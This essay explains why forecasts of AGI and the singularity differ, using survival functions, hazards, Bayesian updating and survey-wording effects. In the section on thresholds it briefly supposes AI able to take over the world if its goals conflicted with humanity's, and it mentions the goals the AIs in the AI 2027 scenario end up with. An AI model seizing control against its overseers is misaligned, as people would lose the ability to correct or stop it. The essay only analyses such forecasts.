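# Disagreement about when the singularity will come, and how to weigh uncertain long-range predictions

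## What is being predicted, and how far apart the predictions are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. People also use the term loosely for the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters often prefer narrower terms: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, or transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Whichever term they use, well-informed people give dates decades apart. In 2026, some expected a decisive step within about a year, while others expected AGI around the middle of the century. Many in both groups said they were very unsure.

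### The idea and its first dates

The argument behind the singularity is older than the current use of the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

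Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for Good's runaway. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it decades earlier in a conversation about accelerating technology, though apparently with ordinary progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and compared its arrival to the rise of humans among animals. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge expected minds greater than ours to have the same kind of advantage over us.

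Vinge also predicted, based on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years too, and would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge allowed that it might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the machines of 1992 could have had ten billion times less computing power than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap.

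In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come around 2045. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with his date of 2029 for human-level AI. He uses "singularity" more specifically than Vinge did, to mean people merging with AI and multiplying the computing power of their brains millions of times.

Kurzweil based the year 2045 mostly on hardware projections, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world would be spending about $10¹² a year on computation, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, and a year's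 production would exceed all human intelligence a billion times over. Kurzweil placed the singularity at this later point, but AI Impacts found it unclear why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. Choosing the earlier threshold would make Kurzweil's date more than a decade earlier without changing the hardware projections.

### Forecasting a date with probabilities

The two years Vinge named amount to a rough probability forecast, with a high chance that the singularity comes between them and a small chance that it comes earlier or later. Forecasters today usually try to put numbers on these chances, and the example of a bus stop shows how.

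A traveller arrives at a stop at a random moment. On the normal timetable a bus comes every 10 minutes, and on the reduced timetable every 40. She does not know which is in force, but thinks the normal one 80% likely. If it is, her wait could be anything up to 10 minutes, with every length equally likely; if the reduced one is in force, anything up to 40. For any time *t* up to 10 minutes, the chance that the bus has come by then is

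0.8 × *t*/10 + 0.2 × *t*/40 = 0.085*t*.

Her probability distribution is the full set of such chances, one for every possible waiting time. A percentile is the time by which the chance of arrival reaches a stated percentage. Her 10th percentile is about 1.2 minutes. Her 50th, called the median, is about 5.9 minutes, so she would take either side of an even bet that the bus comes before then. Her 90th is 20 minutes, because a bus that hasn't come in the first 10 minutes must be running on the reduced timetable, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 20/40 = 0.9. Her 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving one chance in ten that the bus comes sooner than 1.2 minutes and one in ten that it comes later than 20.

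The interval is lopsided, with its lower end less than 5 minutes from the median and its upper end about 14 minutes from it. AI forecasts are usually lopsided in the same direction, because the event cannot come earlier than now but can come very late. People in the field call a distribution over the date of some AI event a "timeline". The median date is the one by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

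Now suppose 8 minutes pass without a bus. The traveller should change her mind about the timetable, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Her starting probabilities, 80% and 20%, are her prior. The likelihood of an observation is the probability of seeing it if a given hypothesis is true. On the normal timetable an empty road for 8 minutes has a probability of 2/10, or 0.2; on the reduced timetable it has a probability of 32/40, or 0.8. The rule is to multiply each prior by its likelihood and then rescale so that the results add up to one:

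- normal timetable: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- reduced timetable: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The two products are equal, so she should now consider the two timetables equally likely. Her median remaining wait is a little under 2 minutes, but she has a one in ten chance of waiting more than another 25 minutes.

Another traveller has waited beside her the whole time, but he started out thinking the two timetables equally likely. His products are 0.10 and 0.40, so he is now 80% sure of the reduced service, and his median further wait is 12 minutes. Their medians were only about 2 minutes apart when they arrived (5.9 and 8 minutes) and are now 10 minutes apart, although both saw the same evidence and did the arithmetic correctly.

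### The forecasts as they stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest central date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029. The main reason they moved their forecasts earlier was an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a more demanding threshold, before 2028.

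Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, also moved his forecast in the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said "at least the better part of a decade". Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, gave a much later date for full automation.

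*Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines the event as the arrival of AI that could take over if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Two further forecasts come from groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The second forecast is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the public website Metaculus that about 1,900 people have answered. Unlike most of the other predicted events, this one includes a physical test. According to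 The Decoder, the system must be able to do things like assemble a car from instructions.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Late 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | April 2030 |
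| Toby Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The last column mixes several kinds of number. Ord and Erdil give medians. AI Futures says that 2027 is likely if there is no slowdown, and Patel says "by 2030" without giving a probability.

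The two LEAP dates need the most care because they are conditional. Panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then estimated when that would happen, assuming it does. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The experts' date of 2050 therefore corresponds to about a 40% chance of AGI by that year (half of 80%). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the median answers of many people as one person's forecast, but it is about seven years later than the latest date in the table.

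The forecasts also differ in age. The LEAP panelists answered in the spring, before the developments that changed the forecasts of Patel and the AI Futures Project, and forecasts of this kind can shift a lot in a short time. The Metaculus estimate was October 2031 when The Decoder reported on it in 2023, but mid-2057 a year earlier. By the end of October 2025, the estimate on the Metaculus question (Anthony 2020) was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. It has since moved about three years earlier. A new survey of the LEAP panel might well produce earlier dates too. But the age of the forecasts can't explain all of the disagreement, because Erdil's 2040 estimate comes from a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published on 27 November 2026.

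The table leaves out the spread around each date. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or from about 2029 to about 2126. Six of the seven central dates above fall inside it. The exception is the AI Futures Project's 2027, which does not flatly contradict Ord, since a superhuman AI researcher could exist for some time before the rate of progress in the wider world doubled. The LEAP experts' conditional forecast is also wide, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

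The dates differ partly because the forecasters are dating different events. They may also start from different priors, as the two travellers did, or use different models to turn evidence into a date. It is unclear how a person should state the uncertainty behind a date when it can span a century and includes some chance that the event never happens. It is also unclear how much agreement on a central date would be worth. Someone who gave a median of 2038 with an 80% interval from 2035 to 2041 would match Ord's entry in the table exactly, but would think it very unlikely that transformative AI arrives by 2032 or has still not arrived in 2060, while Ord takes both possibilities seriously.

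## How much of the disagreement is about which event is meant

Two forecasters can give different years without disagreeing if one is predicting an easier event. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, while the 2040 date Ege Erdil gave Patel in November 2026 is for full automation, so part of the 13-year gap comes from the choice of event. The size of that part is hard to estimate because forecasters also disagree about how long AI would take to get from one event to the other.

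### Four thresholds

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones. An early one is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define by a choice that an AI company might face. The superhuman AI researcher and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" come later. The LEAP survey's definition of AGI belongs somewhere among these. From roughly the least demanding to the most, the four are:

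| Milestone | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system beats a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human work | Forecasting Research Institute |
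| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | Kokotajlo and colleagues |

The tests for the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher both compare AI working without humans to humans working without AI. A company could therefore pass the coding test while its engineers were still doing useful work. The same group used a stricter test in 2025, when the "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* had to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

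The order of the middle two is debatable. A system could be superb at AI research and poor at law, which would make it a superhuman AI researcher but not AGI. But AGI as LEAP defines it may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and in AI research that tenth might include deciding which experiments are worth running. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would meet LEAP's standard of performance, but it wouldn't count as AGI if its developer kept it for internal use or if it cost ten times as much as a human. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a second definition, close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which requires AI to outperform the top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a still higher bar for superintelligence, which must be much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

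The AI Futures forecasters expect these thresholds to be reached close together. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and Toby Ord's essay of the same year gives Kokotajlo's median for matching top experts as 2030. Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030. The gap between the two colleagues' dates for the same threshold was therefore about as large as the gap between Kokotajlo's own dates for the lowest and highest thresholds in the table.

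The thresholds are close together because these forecasters expect automated research to speed up everything after it. Someone who expects no such acceleration will put them further apart. Suppose one forecaster dates the superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI to 2028, while another dates them to 2033 and 2045. If the first published only the earlier threshold and the second only the later one, they would seem to be 18 years apart. The gap would shrink to 6 years if both gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher, but only to 17 if both gave dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. How much of the gap is due to wording therefore depends on which event is used for the comparison, because the forecasters also disagree about the time between the two events.

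### Every task or every occupation

Experiments within surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can affect forecasts, even when the events seem the same. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

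The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The date for occupations should be the earlier one, or the same, because occupations are made up of tasks and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap was not peculiar to one survey, since the same two questions had produced gaps of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

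Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. If both questions describe one event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. But respondents may not have seen the events as so closely connected. For instance, someone might picture tasks as short, separate pieces of work and think that being a surgeon involves more than a list of them.

Only the question about tasks was also preceded by an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. This probably isn't the main explanation for the gap between the forecasts. In Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the forecast for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the forecast for tasks is already above 50%. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 20%, respondents would have to give it at least a 60% chance of holding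 up automation that would otherwise have happened by then.

The order of the questions looks more promising. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later date might be the better considered one. The survey can't show whether the order mattered, because everyone who gave a date for full automation had first answered the questions about jobs.

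Grace and colleagues also found that the form of the question had a large effect even when the event was certainly the same. They asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the chance of reaching the milestone within each. A person with a settled probability distribution would give matching answers, because both sets of answers are points on one curve. But for machines doing every task, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among those who supplied years and after 34 among those who supplied probabilities. Adamczewski reports the same pattern in the individual answers. The median respondent asked for a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, while the median respondent asked about 20 years gave a chance of only 30%.

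Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and combines them, giving a median of 2073, to stop readers from choosing whichever date suits them. Among 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those reported only the earlier date, for tasks. But 2073 is decades from the answer to either question. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree.

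These dates are old. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, mentions a further round in 2024 with results "coming soon", but in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) was still citing the 2023 figures. The latter also misstates the comparison, saying the task question was about AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far easier test than the survey's, and it makes the 69-year gap look like an ordinary difference between an easy event and a hard one.

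### Asking when a panel will agree

A forecast of AGI can be scored only if someone eventually decides whether AGI has arrived. LEAP leaves that decision to its own panel, so its question is when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. One LEAP researcher has defended such questions as a way to reward accurate forecasts on matters that no simple measurement would settle.

The drawback is that panelists are then forecasting opinion. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2040. If it does, she gives a 70% chance that most of the panel will have said so by then. If it doesn't, she gives a 10% chance that they will say so anyway. Her answer for 2040 should be

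0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

If she thought AGI only 10% likely by 2040, the same calculation would give 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16. Her answer can therefore be lower or higher than her real view, and nobody can recover that view without knowing how much she trusts the panel.

An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as its probability. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. If people were asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, someone who thinks an eruption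 51% likely might reasonably answer 100%, because nearly all volcanologists would give the same answer.

Reading the predicted share of panelists as a probability is partly defensible. If the scoring rule penalises the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. If an eruption has a 51% probability and volcanologists are always right about whether it happened, that average is also 51%. But this assumes that respondents work this out, and a panel judging AI progress will be less unanimous than volcanologists judging an eruption. The Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its later question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority.

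People may disagree even about the present. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was already close to AGI, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The LEAP researcher replied that others thought the world had already reached it.

### Thresholds without a sharp edge

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see from below that their route goes into the cloud, and they pack ropes because they won't be able to see far inside it. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually. No single step takes them into the cloud, though they all agree later that they have been through it. The idea of being "inside the cloud" is useful for planning the route but much less useful at the edge. Ord thinks AI may already be at the edge, since an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems counted as AGI. Ord would set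 the bar higher but considers the matter debatable.

For planning, Ord prefers a threshold at which AI dramatically changes the world. His three examples are AI becoming able to take over if its goals conflicted with ours, making half of all people permanently unemployable, and doubling the world's rate of technological progress. One reader replied that these could happen years apart, and that the ability to take over might come well after the other two. A careful forecaster would then need three probability distributions, linked to one another because progress towards one event makes the others more likely.

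Another reader thought the gap would be short, because by the time AI had put half of humanity out of work and doubled the rate of progress, huge numbers of AI systems would be doing AI research, and vastly superhuman AI would soon follow. The first reader could imagine AI doing most paid work for years while still falling short of humans in some ways. The same disagreement about speed separates forecasters over the thresholds in the table.

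Vagueness in the definition matters more when the forecast is precise. Ord's 80% interval is 97 years wide, so moving the threshold by three or four years would hardly change it. The AI Futures Project expects its event in a particular calendar year, and a dispute over whether AI had met the definition could easily last longer than a year.

### Three forecasts for one event

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Ord reports that Erdil's median has moved earlier since then and gives 2045 as a more recent figure, so his 2023 median was later than 2045. Their medians for the same event were therefore more than 18 years apart. The gap is smaller, at 13 years, between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the date of 2040 that Erdil gave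 in November 2026, even though those two dates are for different events. Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil was therefore about how AI would develop.

Experts also disagree about other sharply defined questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are a published list of famous questions in mathematics, so the experts almost certainly had the same event in mind. Across all the questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

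That uncertainty was also large in the three 2023 forecasts. Their distributions had similar shapes, each with a long tail of late dates, and overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. Kokotajlo and Erdil each gave some probability to the years around the other's median.

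## How to describe uncertainty about a single date

Medians alone don't show that forecasts such as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's overlap. To compare two forecasts properly, a reader needs to know how each spreads its probability over the years, which can be written in several equivalent ways.

### The chance so far and the chance next

The cumulative distribution function, *F*(*t*), is the probability that the event has happened by time *t*. The bus traveller's 0.085*t* was an example. The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened yet:

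*S*(*t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*).

The name comes from the study of deaths, but Rodríguez's *Survival Models* lists other uses, including the study of age at marriage and time spent in a job.

The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens in the next moment, given that it has not happened before. It equals the density *f*(*t*), which is the speed at which *F* is rising, divided by the survival function:

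*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *S*(*t*).

To go the other way, add up the hazard from the start to time *t* and take the exponential of minus the total:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*x*) d*x*).

Any one of *F*, *S* and *h* therefore determines the other two. A hazard is a rate rather than a probability, so at a steady hazard of 20% a year, the chance of arrival within a year is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%.

The hazard is worth calculating because it can reveal changes that are easy to miss on a graph of *F*. At the bus stop, the traveller's *F* rises by 0.085 a minute for the first 10 minutes, so her hazard starts at 0.085. After 8 minutes *S* has fallen to 0.32 and the hazard is 0.085/0.32, or about 0.27. At the tenth minute the hazard drops from 0.57 to 0.03, because only the reduced timetable is still possible. The graph of *F* only bends there, but if she is still waiting, a bus is now much less likely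 to come in the next minute.

### Mode, median and mean

The usual summaries of a single distribution can be far apart. Kokotajlo publishes full distributions, and Ord's Forethought essay describes one from early 2026 for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The mode, or most probable year, was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. This forecast is no longer current, because Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier in an April 2026 update.

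The mode can be earlier than the date a forecaster expects, and readers easily confuse the two. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by his modal date. The mode also depends on how time is divided. The most likely single year, 2028, falls in the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, but the most likely term is the next one, with a 35% chance against 28%. Small changes in a forecast can also move the mode. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update noticed that Kokotajlo's modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028, although the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%.

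The median is steadier, but it doesn't depend on how late the late dates are. Moving all the probability after 2050 to the year 3000 would leave the median at 2030.

The mean does take account of late dates. Rodríguez shows that it equals the area under the survival function. Ord's figures include a 10% chance that the event comes within one year, a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years, and the chance for each presidential term. If straight lines join these points, the area up to 2051 is about 8 years, which puts the mean at 2034 even if the event is certain to come by 2051. If the last 10% of the probability instead falls an average of 100 years after 2051, the mean is 2044. So the mean depends heavily on the latest dates in the forecast, which Kokotajlo, like everyone else, knows least about.

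The figures for presidential terms also give the survival function and a rough hazard. In the table below, the chance for each term is Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's distribution, and the other numbers are calculated from those chances. The medians again assume straight lines between the known points.

| Term ending | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of no arrival by its end | Chance of arrival in the term, if not before | Median date, if no arrival by its end |
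|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 28% | 2033 |
| January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 49% | About 2042 |
| January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 35% | About 2049 |

The average hazard per year is about 11% until January 2029, 17% in the next term and 11% in the one after, then about 6% until 2051. Kokotajlo thus expected a few years of unusually high hazard followed by a long stretch of lower hazard. If the event had not happened by January 2033, the median further wait would be more than 9 years, nearly twice the initial wait of 5 years.

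These later medians are right only if the forecaster learns nothing in the meantime except that the event has not happened, which is unrealistic. Still, a median should normally move later as uneventful time passes. Once *S* has fallen to 0.72, the new median is the date when *S* reaches 0.36, which must be later than the date when it reaches 0.5. A forecaster whose median slips by a year or two may therefore not have changed their mind.

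### How newspapers found a large delay

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI passing the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team had tried to describe what they thought most likely on the main questions, and that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode for the dates.

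In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, said the team now thought autonomous coding likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as its new horizon for superintelligence. Readers could easily conclude that the forecast had slipped by about six years.

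The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared 2027, which was a mode, with a different kind of number from a new computer model. The newspapers had also attributed the default results on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but those results used Lifland's parameters, and Kokotajlo's dates were earlier.

The shifts are smaller when medians are compared with medians and modes with modes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's mode seems to have moved by only about one year, from 2027 in the scenario to 2028 as reported by Ord.

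The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The Guardian story also mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying the team's timelines were already longer than that when they published. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked whether the team had contacted the press, and the team said it had written to every publication. Only one answered, and it denied that anything was wrong.

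The number from the model was the date it gives when every parameter has its median value, and the team warns that this can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations. Suppose, for example, that a project has two stages, one after the other, each with a constant hazard of about 14% a year and therefore a median duration of 5 years. Adding the medians gives 10 years, but the chance of finishing both stages within 10 years is only 40%, and the median for the whole project is about 12 years. The project's median is longer because either stage could take far longer than 5 years, but neither could finish more than 5 years early.

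The difference is larger with modes. Under a constant hazard, the most likely moment for a stage to end is right at the start, so the two stages' modes add up to zero, while the mode for the whole project is about 7 years. Someone who writes a scenario step by step, giving each step its most likely duration, can therefore arrive at a date earlier than the most likely date for completing them all. The details of a scenario are even less probable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in *AI 2027* end up with, and any other specific choice would also have been unlikely.

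### When the event may never happen

The survival functions so far have all eventually fallen to zero. If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI never comes, their survival function levels off at 0.05. The area under it is then infinite, however early the other 95% of the probability falls. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* describes the mean as infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date, and undefined if "never" counts as no date at all. AGI might never arrive if, for example, a catastrophe came first or it were permanently banned.

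The median date is still defined as long as the chance that the event ever happens is above one half. Rodríguez compares this to marriage. Nobody can calculate the average age at marriage for a population that includes people who never marry, but there can still be an age by which half the population has married.

The alternative is to consider only the cases in which the event does happen. If *S*(∞) is the probability of "never", the conditional survival function is

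*S*\*(*t*) = (*S*(*t*) − *S*(∞)) / (1 − *S*(∞)).

If we assume the singularity will happen eventually, the probability that it hasn't happened yet falls to zero over time, so the date can have a mean. The median conditional on this assumption is always earlier than the unconditional median, and someone who hears only the year can't tell which median it is.

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is conditional in this way, with 2100 as the cut-off. If the event has a probability *p* of happening by the cut-off, the unconditional median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/*p*. The experts' *p* of 0.8 gives 62.5%, which corresponds to the rough date of 2057 given earlier. A *p* of 0.6 would give 83% and a considerably later date, and for any *p* below 0.5 there would be no median before 2100.

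Conditioning changes the hazard as well as the median:

| Period | Unconditional chance of AGI by the end of the period | Average hazard per year, unconditional | Average hazard per year, if AGI comes before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 to 2050 | 40% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 60% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

The experts' answers imply an almost constant hazard across these 26 years. The conditional version makes progress seem to speed up only because it leaves out every future in which AGI has not come by 2100. In the remaining futures, AGI must arrive within a shrinking number of years. The unconditional forecast has no 90th percentile before 2100, since the chance of AGI by then is only 80%, so an 80% interval for it would have no upper end this century.

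The AI Futures Project's recent dates carry a condition of another kind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the team now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Before that, their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. The condition can make a large difference. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an event by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is

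0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

She could truthfully call the event likely if nobody slows things down and unlikely overall.

### Always twenty years away

A forecaster can keep saying that AI is about twenty years away and still be coherent, although this is an old complaint about expert predictions. Suppose the hazard is always 3.5% a year. The waiting time then has an exponential distribution, with survival function *S*(*t*) = exp(−0.035*t*). As NIST's *Exponential* explains, the median is 0.693 divided by the hazard, here 19.8 years, and the mean is 1 divided by the hazard, here 28.6 years. If ten years pass without the event, *S* has fallen to 0.70, but it will take another 19.8 years to fall to half of that, so the median remaining wait is unchanged. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 1990, 2000 and 2010 need not have been ignoring the evidence.

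A coherent forecast can still be a poor one. If the hazard had been 3.5% a year since Good's 1965 paper, the chance of reaching 2026 without the event would have been about 12%. That chance is too large to rule out a 3.5% hazard, but anyone who was unsure of the figure should be inclined to lower it.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have at times looked like this. The AI Futures Project lists his December 2022 median as 2027, about four and a half years ahead, and his January 2026 median as December 2030, about five years ahead. But a constant hazard doesn't explain the whole record. His median stayed at 2027 until January 2025, while a constant hazard would have pushed it back by two years. When he moved it to 2028 the following month, the main reason given was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about AI benchmarks.

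### When the hazard itself is uncertain

Few people who forecast AI would claim to know the hazard. Take someone who thinks there are two possibilities, equally likely: AGI is close and the hazard is 20% a year, or something important is missing and the hazard is 2% a year. The survival function is the average of the two:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5 exp(−0.2*t*) + 0.5 exp(−0.02*t*).

The cumulative probability reaches one half after 9 years, so this person's median is 9 years. That is far from the median under either possibility, which would be 3.5 years if the hazard were 20% a year and about 35 years if it were 2%. The 80% interval runs from 1 year to 80 years.

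If five years pass without AGI, the probability of that outcome was exp(−1) = 0.37 under the high hazard and exp(−0.1) = 0.90 under the low one. Bayes' rule then changes their weights from 50% each to 29% for the high hazard and 71% for the low one. The median further wait is now about 18 years, which puts the median date about 23 years after the start. The original median was 9 years after the start, so the date has moved about 14 years later solely because AGI did not arrive in the first five years.

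Both possible hazards are constant, but the person's overall hazard falls from 11% a year at the start to about 7% after five years. A falling hazard can therefore mean that the forecaster is gradually learning that the problem is hard, even if progress isn't slowing.

With many possible hazards instead of two, the effect becomes stronger. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked this out for a different problem, the chance that a delayed reward disappears before anyone can collect it. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, someone who doesn't know the hazard should weight every possible value by its probability. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives the case in which the possible hazards themselves follow an exponential distribution, with an average of *k*. The survival function is then

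*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *kt*).

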